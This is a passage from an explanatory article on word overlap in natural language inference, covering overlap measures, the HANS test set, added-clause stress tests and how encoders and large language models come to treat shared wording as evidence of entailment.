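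The lower limit holds because each insertion or deletion changes the length by only one character. The distance is 21 in the sledding child example, all from deleting words that the hypothesis leaves out. It is only 3 in the hug example, where the edits turn "lady" into "man". Containment is 1 in both cases. The difference in length accounts for 7 edits in each of pairs A and B, which is the whole distance for pair A, while pair B needs 10 more.

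Longer sentences also have room for more differences. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) report an average distance of 101 characters for a dataset whose sentences average 16 tokens, and averages between 6 and 27 characters for four datasets whose sentences average seven to nine tokens. But unlike the first dataset, those four were written mostly by replacing words in one sentence to make the other, so the pairs in those four probably do share more wording. The raw distances don't show how much of the gap comes from length and how much from shared wording.

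The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the longer string, which gives a value between 0 and 1. *Automated languages phylogeny from Levenshtein distance* (2009) did this to compare words across languages. *HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew reading-comprehension dataset, subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity:

similarity = 1 − D / max(|p|, |h|)

Normalising the distance makes long and short pairs easier to compare, but it does not remove the effect of unequal lengths. If the premise is four times as long as the hypothesis, the normalised distance is at least 0.75, even if the hypothesis is copied word for word from the premise. This matters for datasets such as ANLI, where the premises are whole passages.

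Sentence length also distorts overlap ratios. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares English sentences that differ only in one noun phrase. The sentences share over 60% of their words when they are five words long and over 91% when they average 23 words, because a replacement of the same size makes up a smaller part of a longer sentence.

Word order affects the distance too. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text, so a move takes at least one deletion and one insertion, or several substitutions. *Addendum to Lecture 3* (Teufel, 2014) gives the example of "cat" and "act", which are two edits apart although they have the same letters. Moving a long word within a sentence can take many more edits, but it does not change containment or Jaccard.

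Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) may have found an effect of this kind in *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources*. Native speakers rewrote about 5,000 standard Basque NLI items in three dialects, and the researchers measured the character distance between each rewritten sentence and its original. This distance measures how much the rewriting changed a sentence, not how much a premise and hypothesis overlap. It averaged 24.7 for the Central dialect and 15.6 for the Western one. The researchers had expected the Western dialect to be further from the standard, because it is peripheral and standard Basque is based largely on Central dialects. However, the linguist who wrote the Central versions often changed the word order, while the Western versions mostly kept it. The researchers therefore doubt that the distance is a good measure of dialect in languages with free word order.

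Finally, character distance counts similarly spelled words as partial matches, which is useful for inflected forms. "Dog" and "dogs" are one edit apart, but a simple word-based measure treats them as different words. The two measures differ more in Basque, where a word can take many endings. But similar spelling is a poor guide to meaning. "Paid" is one edit from "said" and two from "pay". *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) compares German words with similar Bavarian ones. Correct translations were 2.07 edits apart on average, inflected forms of the translations 2.13, and pairs that were not translations 2.72. The ranges overlapped heavily, so the distance could not reliably pick out the right word.

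### Overlap in tokens

For most language models, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into subword tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, and gives the model a number for each. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words and unusual spellings often break into several. If "paid" and "said" each have their own token, the model receives two unrelated numbers. It may have learned during training how the words are spelled, but the numbers don't show that the words differ by one letter.

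*Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects* (2023) measures overlap in these units, although between datasets rather than sentences. If S is the set of different tokens in the training data and T the set in the test data, the overlap is:

token overlap = |S ∩ T| / |T|

With the premise's tokens as S and the hypothesis's tokens as T, the same formula gives the containment of a single NLI item.

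Token overlap can change when the other measures do not. Suppose a hypothesis has five different words and shares four of them with the premise, so that containment is 0.8. Someone then respells one of the shared words in both sentences, as when Bengoetxea and colleagues' annotators changed Spanish "misma" to "mihma". Containment is still 0.8, and the character distance may not change either. But if the tokenizer had one token for each original word and splits "mihma" into three new ones, the hypothesis now shares six of its seven tokens, and token overlap rises from 0.8 to 0.86. Two unrelated words can also share a token, such as the ending "ing". Token overlap therefore measures only how much of the input is identical, not how similar the two sentences are to the model.

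### Choosing a measure

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri say they chose Levenshtein distance because they wanted to measure surface features, and they consider Jaccard, semantic similarity and BLEU (a translation score based on shared runs of words) to be more about meaning. They rejected perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, because it depends on the model and its training data. They also followed *IMPLI* (Stowe, Utama and Gurevych, 2022), which had used Levenshtein distance on similar data.

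The objection to semantic similarity is reasonable, since a measure that matches synonyms would count overlap between sentences that share no words. The objection is weaker against Jaccard and BLEU, which compare only the words themselves. Jaccard is arguably closer to the usual meaning of lexical overlap than a count of letters is.

Levenshtein distance makes more sense for datasets like IMPLI, where many pairs differ by a single word or phrase and the order stays the same. Even there, counting characters adds some noise, because the distance depends on how the words are spelled. "Competition is dropping prices" entails "Competition is reducing prices", while "The gun kicked back into my shoulder" does not entail "The mule kicked back into my shoulder". Each pair differs by one word, so the word distance is 1 for both, but the character distances are 5 and 3.

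The measures often agree in practice. *Tübingen-CL at SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) found a correlation of 0.78 between word overlap and normalised character distance on English sentence pairs. Word overlap was the better predictor of how related people judged the sentences to be, with a correlation of 0.593 against 0.513. Counting only content words raised this slightly, to 0.604. However, a measure that predicts relatedness well may still be a poor predictor of entailment.

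Containment is the natural measure for testing whether a model answers "entailment" because it has seen the hypothesis's words in the premise. It is 1 for every pair in McCoy and colleagues' HANS. Adding word distance helps test whether the model notices a change in word order, as pairs A and B illustrate. Character distance is better suited to studying changes in spelling, and token overlap is better suited to comparing sentences in the form a particular model receives them.

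Raw character distance is a risky way to explain a fall in accuracy between two versions of a test set. It can rise because the sentences share fewer words, but also because they are longer or their words are in a different order. It can also stay the same when overlap changes, because shorter sentences can offset a loss of shared words. Reporting containment and sentence length alongside it would help to rule out these possibilities.

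## Do models treat overlap as evidence of entailment?

A model that treats overlap as evidence of entailment should make two kinds of mistake. If the premise and hypothesis share all their words but the hypothesis does not follow, the model should tend to answer "entailment". If someone adds irrelevant words to an entailed hypothesis, which reduces its overlap with the premise, the model should become more likely to answer "neutral". Researchers have tested both predictions.

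### HANS

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) so that every word of each hypothesis also occurs in its premise. It tests for three faulty rules, or heuristics, that a model might have learned.

| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that... | Example where the rule works | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The banker near the judge saw the actor → The banker saw the actor | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
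| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words in the premise | The artist and the student called the judge → The student called the judge | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept → The artist slept |

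The heuristics are nested, because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run uses only words from the premise. To keep the groups apart, McCoy and colleagues placed each item under the narrowest heuristic that covers it, so in the lexical overlap items the hypothesis never appears as an unbroken run in the premise.

A program generated the items from templates. One template has a premise of the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" and a hypothesis that joins the second noun to the verb, as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five others. Each template has 1,000 items, so there are 10,000 items for each heuristic, half of them entailments.

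McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out other ways of reaching the answer. A model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, without comparing it to any premise, so the researchers chose a vocabulary in which nearly any noun could plausibly do, or undergo, any of the actions. To avoid grammar that a model might never have seen, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each of the relevant constructions. For example, a model can work out that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" only if it has learned that a clause can follow "believed".

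HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to separate in these sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge in return. Answers of neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment.

The four models tested were all trained on MNLI. DA compares the words of the two sentences without information about word order. ESIM reads each sentence in sequence, SPINN combines words according to a grammatical analysis, and BERT is an encoder widely used in NLI research. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage correct on entailed items, then on non-entailed ones.

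| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 97 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 2 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |

Random guessing would score about 50% in every HANS column. All four models were close to perfect where the heuristics give the right answer, but nine of their twelve scores where the heuristics give the wrong answer are below 10%. DA could not get some items right because it ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". The other three models had access to word order but still mostly failed.

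BERT's few successes came from particular constructions. It was right 39% of the time on conjunctions such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". But it was also wrong on 23% of the entailed conjunctions, so some of that success probably came from answering "non-entailment" more often whenever a sentence contained "and". Given sentences such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed about half the time, but it never did so for "The lawyer danced". BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and the object.

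These models scored 67% to 84% on MNLI, which they could not have done by always answering "entailment" or by using overlap alone. *Don't Learn, Ground* ranked the hypotheses for 100 SNLI premises by BLEU, labelling the closest one entailment and the furthest one contradiction, and got only 39% right. So the models must combine overlap with other information, though on HANS overlap usually determines their answer.

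HANS has no items with low overlap, however, so it can't show how models' answers would change with less overlap. Its items also share features other than overlap, such as a hypothesis shorter than the premise in every subsequence and constituent item, and a model might associate short hypotheses with entailment. Length can't explain why BERT did worst on the subject-object swaps, though, because the premise and hypothesis are equally long there.

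BERT made the same kind of mistake on another group's test set, which uses different vocabulary and includes comparisons such as a cat being "not more nasty" than a dog. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT correctly labelled all of the entailed pairs but only 26% to 28% of the non-entailed pairs, which again reused the premise's words.

### How people did on HANS

A model's failure on HANS is weaker evidence that it relies on overlap if people fail too. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of the items to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and to three linguists unfamiliar with the project. The linguists averaged 97% accuracy and the workers 76%. In an earlier study, the same population of workers averaged 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder than MNLI for them too.

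The workers scored 75% on entailed items and 77% on non-entailed ones, so their mistakes went both ways, as one would expect from people who find the sentences confusing or are working quickly. BERT's mistakes were almost all false entailments. The workers' overall score of 76% does not by itself rule out the same bias, because someone who labelled every entailed item correctly and half of the others would score 75%. Their similar scores on the two kinds of item also make it unlikely that the non-entailed items are simply harder or mislabelled.

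The figures describe careful readers, though, because McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of their 200 participants for missing at least one of ten control questions. Five of the controls were negations, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" followed by "The doctor did not see the lawyer". A person who said yes whenever two sentences looked alike would have failed these and been excluded. People do make some mistakes of this type. In an older experiment, some participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" and then said that Jerry had played the violin.

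### Adding "and true is true"

A year before HANS, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, examined 100 mistakes by one of the best MNLI models of the time and attributed 29% of them to overlap. In these cases, the model had labelled neutral or contradictory pairs with many shared words as entailment, or entailments with few shared words as neutral.

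One test of the effect of low overlap adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. Because the added clause is always true, "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" follows from a premise exactly when "The country's history has been turbulent" does. The label therefore stays the same, but a smaller share of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. A separate test adds the same clause five times to the premise instead, to see whether long premises distract a model.

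The six models predate BERT and turn each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing the two. The table gives their accuracy on the genres they were trained on.

| Model | Original | Added to hypothesis | Added to premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
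| Simple BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 48.0 |

The longer hypotheses lowered the models' accuracy by 10 to 27 points and increased the share of errors that were false "neutral" answers, as an overlap bias predicts. On the original items, that share was 33% to 39% for each model. With the extra clause, it was 43% for the stacked BiLSTM and 74% to 86% for the others. Naik and colleagues conclude that models use similar wording as a strong signal for entailment and fall back on "neutral" when it is missing.

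The results for the longer premises complicate this. Half of the six words in the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent" occur in the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history". Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis lowers this share, the containment, from 0.5 to 0.33, while adding the clause to the premise leaves containment at 0.5. Yet the longer premises lowered the models' accuracy by 10 to 26 points, and three of the six models lost more accuracy with the longer premises than with the longer hypotheses.

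Naik and colleagues count both changes as a loss of similarity, which is right for some measures, such as Jaccard similarity, which falls from 0.23 to 0.19 in this example wherever the clause goes. But it is also possible that any strange clause makes the input hard for these models to classify, and that they usually output "neutral" for such inputs. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no version of it adds an equally strange clause while leaving every measure of overlap unchanged.

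A third test supports the same conclusion. Adding the clause "and false is not true" lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average. The models gave more false "neutral" answers, rather than the false contradictions one would expect given that "not" is a well-known clue to contradiction. The researchers suggest that the loss of overlap mattered more than the negation.

HANS and the added clauses therefore support different conclusions. Because HANS tests only complete overlap, it can show that a model fails to use grammar in that case, but not how the model handles partial overlap. The added clauses can show that a model is sensitive to words that should not matter, but they change more than the overlap. Agreement between the two tests would be most convincing if both were run on the same model, but these studies tested different ones.

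### Are the sentences too unnatural?

Nobody normally says "and true is true", and few people write "The lawyer by the actor ran". A model might fail on such sentences because they are unlike anything in its training data, and that failure would matter less for ordinary text.

Naik and colleagues asked three annotators to label a sample of their items. Their labels matched the original ones for 91% of the items with a longer hypothesis and 85% of those with a longer premise, which is similar to the agreement on ordinary MNLI items. This agreement and the linguists' 97% on HANS show that people can understand these sentences. A model that understands English as well as people do should understand them too.

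That addresses the complaint that the tests are unfair, but it doesn't show that overlap caused the errors, because people may cope better than models with strange sentences in general. Naik and colleagues provide better evidence, using more natural sentences. They took sentences from MNLI and replaced one word with its opposite, producing pairs such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Overlap is high in these pairs, and the label is almost always contradiction. The six models scored between 6% and 36%, and on average 86% of their errors were false entailments.

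Some of those errors may occur because the models haven't learned which words are opposites. The best model on this test tended to succeed on pairs of opposites that had appeared in contradictions in its training data. But a model that hasn't learned how "love" and "hate" are related could just as well predict "neutral", so this doesn't fully explain why the models mostly predicted "entailment".

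The objection still has some merit regarding how common the problem is. The 2020 study of influence functions found less reliance on overlap in natural examples than in HANS, so a HANS score is probably a poor estimate of how many mistakes overlap causes on everyday text.

### Larger encoders and longer training

The results for BERT in 2019 do not hold for every encoder. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned encoders of different sizes on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS after one and after six passes through the training data. They trained each model six times and reported the median.

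| Encoder | Passes | MNLI | Entailed | Non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

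RoBERTa-large had a median accuracy of 96% after six passes, and Bandel and colleagues describe it as having practically solved this part of HANS. RoBERTa-base gained 67 points on the non-entailed items between one pass and six, but only 1.2 points on MNLI. Two encoders can therefore have similar MNLI scores even if one of them wrongly predicts entailment for nearly every pair in which the subject and object are swapped.

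Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by subtracting accuracy on the non-entailed items from accuracy on the entailed ones. A smaller gap is an improvement only if accuracy on the entailed items holds up. With longer training, BERT-base's gap fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, but the average of its two scores rose only from about 50% to 53%. It predicted entailment less often, but was still hardly better than chance at distinguishing entailed items from non-entailed ones. RoBERTa-base did get better at this, with its average rising from about 55% to 87%.

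These results cover only the lexical overlap heuristic, not the other two in HANS. That may be why RoBERTa-large did much worse on non-entailed HANS items in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, though a different amount of training could also explain it.

BERT-base, which many researchers still use, continues to treat overlap as evidence of entailment. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned it ten times with different random seeds. Its accuracy averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, where it answered "entailment" for about 95% of the items. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base had an accuracy of 9.5% ± 9.8 points on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. With that much variation, a single training run is weak evidence of how strong the bias is.

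### LLMs on HANS

A prompted LLM may not have been fine-tuned on MNLI, so it might not share the bias. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight LLMs on 3,000 items for each heuristic. The table shows results for four of them when the prompt contained no solved examples. As before, the figure for entailed items comes first, followed by the figure for non-entailed items.

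| Items | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | LLaMA2-Chat-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 85.6 | 76.2 | 54.3 | 49.4 |
| Lexical overlap | 96.7 / 100.0 | 81.3 / 97.7 | 99.0 / 42.2 | 53.9 / 96.2 |
| Subsequence | 95.8 / 73.5 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 57.9 / 73.9 |
| Constituent | 96.7 / 80.0 | 77.9 / 47.2 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 48.8 / 75.9 |

GPT-4 made no mistakes on the non-entailed items where BERT had swapped the doctor and the lawyer. Its errors were mostly on items where the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise. Containment is 1 in all three groups, so the number of shared words cannot explain why GPT-4 did so much worse in two of them. GPT-4 may be responding to copied phrases, or the grammar in those two groups may be harder. Some of the subsequence sentences, like the one about Jerry's violin, also mislead people.

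Asking a model to reason before answering did not reliably help. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed constituent items from 80.0% to 94.0%, but lowered it on subsequence items from 73.5% to 61.3%. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, Gemini-Pro had to decide whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended the bankers. It wrote several steps of reasoning, including that the two sentences were syntactically identical, and answered "entailment".

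They also tried adding clauses like those of Naik and colleagues. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the hypothesis ended with something like "and green is not red", and to 67.4% when clauses such as "and red is red" appeared five times in various positions. So irrelevant words still reduced LLMs' accuracy in 2024. These clauses have the same weakness as the originals, since they make the text strange as well as changing the overlap.

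Newer LLMs still do worse on HANS than on MNLI. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o, asked only for "yes" or "no", scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight models without step-by-step reasoning in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*. Qwen3-235B scored 86.3% on MNLI and 76.2% on HANS, Gemma 3 27B scored 82.6% and 73.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.8% and 65.5%.

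The raw figures understate the gap between MNLI and HANS for these three models, because HANS has only two labels, so random guessing scores higher on it. Qwen3 covers 79% of the distance between chance and a perfect score on MNLI, but only 52% on HANS.

But these newer studies report one accuracy for all of HANS, which is not enough to identify an overlap bias. Qwen3's 76.2% almost exactly matches the crowd workers' score, and their errors were balanced. If Qwen3's errors are balanced too, it has trouble with the sentences but no bias toward predicting entailment. If its errors are all false entailments, it gets every entailed item right and only about half of the others.

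Many of GPT-4o's errors on HANS may have been false entailments. Min and colleagues added an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence to the prompt, which is a diagram of who did what to whom. GPT-4o then gave 1,759 more non-entailment answers on HANS, and its accuracy rose from 82% to 87%. Most of the extra non-entailment answers must have been correct for accuracy to rise that much. But the diagrams lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%. The researchers think the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording and did not help GPT-4o understand the sentences better.

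### GPT-5.1 on ordinary sentences

Sun and colleagues also looked for an overlap bias in GPT-5.1 using ordinary MNLI items. They selected items with overlap above 0.8 and items with overlap below 0.2, kept the three labels equally common in each set, and counted how often the model gave each answer. An unbiased model would give each answer about a third of the time. GPT-5.1 leaned towards "entailment" on the high-overlap items and towards "neutral" on the low-overlap items. Naik and colleagues had found the same two tendencies in pre-BERT models.

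The lean is clearest for a related feature, similarity of meaning, as measured by the program BERTScore. When the sentences had very similar meanings, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 40.7% of 3,000 items and "neutral" for 24.0%. When their meanings were dissimilar, it answered "entailment" for 24.7% and "neutral" for 44.0%. These rates differ from an even three-way split by roughly 7 to 11 points, a much weaker lean than BERT-base's 95% on HANS, but too large to be an accident of sampling.

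This design uses natural sentences and avoids the objection to HANS, but its items differ in more than the chosen feature. When a neutral hypothesis closely resembles its premise, many readers may accept it as probably true. GPT-5.1 could then answer "entailment" because its threshold differs from that of MNLI's annotators.

It is less clear whether step-by-step reasoning removes the bias. Sun and colleagues built two sets of items that combine several possible shortcuts, and tested four models with reasoning off and on. With three shortcuts per item, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 70.7% to 87.9%, but Claude Opus 4.7's only from 81.9% to 82.3%. With five shortcuts, no model gained more than 2.3 points, and none exceeded 63.4%.

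High overlap is one of the five shortcuts, so these scores do not isolate its effect. The labels are also debatable. In the neutral items, the premise describes someone with a gender-neutral name and a mostly male occupation, and the hypothesis calls that person "he". Sun and colleagues label these pairs neutral because the premise doesn't mention the person's gender. A reader who took "he" as simply referring to the same person would label them entailments and could not score above 67%. Low scores may therefore reflect this reading of the pronoun rather than a failure to look past shared words.

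### Other reasons for answering "entailment"

Some LLMs tend to give the same answer whatever the sentences are. When Yuan and colleagues put three solved MNLI examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B labelled every entailed HANS item correctly and every non-entailed one incorrectly. It was probably answering "entailment" to nearly everything rather than relying on overlap, because its accuracy on ordinary MNLI items was 35.6%, barely above chance. Without solved examples, Mistral-7B leaned towards non-entailment and missed about half of the entailed items in each group.

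*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that current models, including reasoning models, still show extreme preferences of this kind, some for "yes" and others for "no". It therefore measures accuracy separately on items whose correct answer is "yes" and items whose correct answer is "no", and uses the lower figure as the model's score. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0. Reporting HANS results this way would reveal strong preferences that an average can obscure.

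A model's preference for "yes" or "no" can also depend on the logical form of the question. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025), LLMs leaned towards "yes" on ordinary propositional logic, but towards "no" on statements about what must be the case. Changing that kind of wording could alter a model's answers even if the overlap stays the same.

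A general preference for the label "entailment" probably does not explain most of the newer models' errors on HANS. Sun and colleagues tried two methods, DC and BC, that correct for a model's tendency to favour certain labels. These methods raised HANS accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.4 points, depending on the model and the prompt. If Qwen3's errors came mainly from a preference for "entailment", correcting for it should have helped more.

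An LLM might also affirm a hypothesis because it saw the hypothesis stated as a fact in its training data. Given a premise about the weather and the hypothesis "Paris is in France", it could answer "entailment" although the premise says nothing about Paris. HANS mostly avoids this problem because its sentences are about unnamed doctors and actors, so there are no facts to recall. The control for plausibility also helps. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests plausibility separately by comparing nested sentences about likely and unlikely events. Its examples include Gemini reasoning from associations between the words and getting the structure wrong. MNLI has no such controls, so a lean towards "entailment" on its items could have several causes at once.

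### Does overlap affect how LLMs represent sentences?

An LLM could give the right answer while still storing sentences with similar wording as if they had similar meanings. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for this inside the models by measuring how far apart the embeddings of different sentences were. An LLM processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers. An embedding represents the whole sentence and is either the average of these lists or the list for the last token.

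They used sets of three sentences. One set starts with "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake". Its paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon", and its distractor, which reuses the same words with a different meaning, is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". If a is the original, p the paraphrase, d the distractor and D the distance between two embeddings, the model succeeds when:

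D(a, p) < min { D(a, d), D(p, d) }

The two sentences with the same meaning must be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, this would happen a third of the time.

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often failed at every layer. They did worst around the middle layers and improved towards the end. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the later layers. Two models trained specifically to produce embeddings were almost perfect when the distractor changed a person's name, but did much worse when it changed a colour, a size or who did what to whom. HANS tests these kinds of difference, and even training for similarity of meaning does not seem to make models fully sensitive to them.

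The results do not show that the same LLMs would answer an NLI question incorrectly. A prompted model can use the individual words and their order to answer, instead of comparing two averaged embeddings. GPT-4's perfect score on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap items shows that an LLM can get such cases right. Rizwan and colleagues say that their tests of the layers reveal what information is present but do not establish a causal mechanism. Distance is also symmetric, so even an ideal embedding of this kind could not replace an NLI judgement, which depends on which sentence is the premise.

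Studies that use embeddings to measure similarity of meaning may partly be measuring shared wording. Rizwan and colleagues gave BERTScore a document, its real summary and a distractor that copied the document's wording without summarising it. The distractor scored at least as high as the real summary 64% of the time. Sun and colleagues used BERTScore to select the pairs with "similar meanings" on which GPT-5.1 favoured "entailment". Some of those pairs may have scored highly because they shared words, so the 40.7% figure probably reflects overlap as well as meaning.

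## Why do models learn the overlap shortcut, and can training remove it?

Models learn the overlap shortcut mainly because it works on their training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs with full overlap that are entailments and 261 that are not, so answering "entailment" whenever overlap is full is right 89% of the time. The narrower heuristics are right even more often. The subsequence heuristic has 1,274 supporting pairs and 72 exceptions, and the constituent heuristic has 1,004 supporting pairs and 58 exceptions.

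In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a missing negation means contradiction, and keep using the overlap shortcut for everything else. That leaves 128 exceptions without this cue, such as the pair "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", where the first sentence does not entail the second.

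Training gives a model little reason to learn so few exceptions, because it minimises a loss averaged over all examples:

average loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ_i

Here ℓ_i is the penalty on example i, and N is 392,702 for MNLI. A model that gets all 261 exceptions wrong loses less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. Early in training, the supporting examples outweigh the exceptions by about eight to one. Later, once the model predicts the supporting examples confidently, they add almost nothing to the loss, and the exceptions make up more of the remaining loss. A model may therefore still learn the exceptions, but will tend to learn them late.

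McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the data, though the model's design could also be at fault. Earlier work had found that BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires it to tell subjects from objects. So it probably had the information it needed to recognize that "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor", but MNLI did not make clear that this information mattered.

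### Taking the exceptions away

If models learn from the few exceptions, removing them should make the bias worse. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They counted 727 non-entailments with full overlap in MNLI, which differs from McCoy and colleagues' count, presumably because the two groups had different rules for what counts as the same word. They then removed increasing numbers of the non-entailments with the most overlap and fine-tuned encoders on the remaining data.

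Trained on all of MNLI, the pre-trained encoders scored between 62.5% (BERT-base) and 77.1% (RoBERTa-large) on HANS. A BERT-base without pre-training scored 49.9%, which is chance. After the researchers removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained encoders were near chance too. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference. Pre-training seems to help encoders generalise from a few exceptions to the shortcut, but they still seem to need those exceptions.

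Tu and colleagues also found that BERT learns the exceptions slowly. Its loss on non-entailments with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 passes through the data to approach zero. Its accuracy on held-out examples of this kind levelled off around the tenth pass, while its overall MNLI accuracy levelled off by about the fifth. Researchers who end training when MNLI accuracy stops improving may do so before the model has learned the exceptions.

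Training on MNLI together with SNLI and two collections of paraphrases raised BERT-base from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS but did not help RoBERTa. Nearly all of BERT's gain was on the lexical overlap items, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy on the subsequence items barely changed (52.7% to 53.1%). This could be because 85% of the 727 exceptions to the shortcut in MNLI are of the lexical overlap type.

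### The bias at low overlap

HANS covers only full overlap. Rajaee and colleagues studied the whole range of overlap by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and testing them on all of SNLI, grouped by containment. Each cell gives accuracy on entailed items, then on non-entailed ones.

| Containment | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 / 13.3 | 99.7 / 17.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 92.9 / 83.0 | 95.9 / 92.7 |
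| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2 / 86.2 | 91.5 / 84.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2 / 91.9 | 85.8 / 90.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5 / 95.1 | 78.5 / 93.8 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 / 96.7 | 68.6 / 96.0 |
| 0 | 61.6 / 95.2 | 77.2 / 93.6 |

The strong lean towards "entailment" occurs only at full overlap. If even one word of the hypothesis is missing from the premise, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items rises from 13.3% to 83.0%. The lean towards "non-entailment" builds gradually and covers much more of the range of overlap. Rajaee and colleagues call this second lean the reverse word-overlap bias and note that earlier work mostly ignored it.

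Some of this pattern may not be bias. SNLI has few non-entailments with full overlap, and Rajaee and colleagues warn that such rare groups contain noisy labels, so 13.3% may be too low. Entailed items with little overlap may also be harder. For example, "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" entails "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game". A model that doesn't connect "table" with "flat surface" could answer "neutral" without using overlap. Random guessing would also favour non-entailment, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment. Still, the accuracies move in opposite directions over most of the range, as one would expect if overlap affected the answers.

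### Does the bias come from pre-training?

Rajaee and colleagues also tested BERT before any training on NLI. They put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to "yes", "maybe" and "no" as fillers. It got 57.5% of HANS's entailed items right and 53.1% of the non-entailed ones, so it had almost no bias toward either answer. After fine-tuning on 16 examples, its accuracy was 73.2% on entailed items and 34.4% on non-entailed ones. After 32 examples, it was 98.3% and 3.3%.

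The researchers conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning, but the zero-shot result is rather weak evidence for this because the model scored only 42% on MNLI before fine-tuning. A model that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to show a bias. Pre-training could also leave a model ready to pick up on overlap, which would fit with how few examples it needed to do so.

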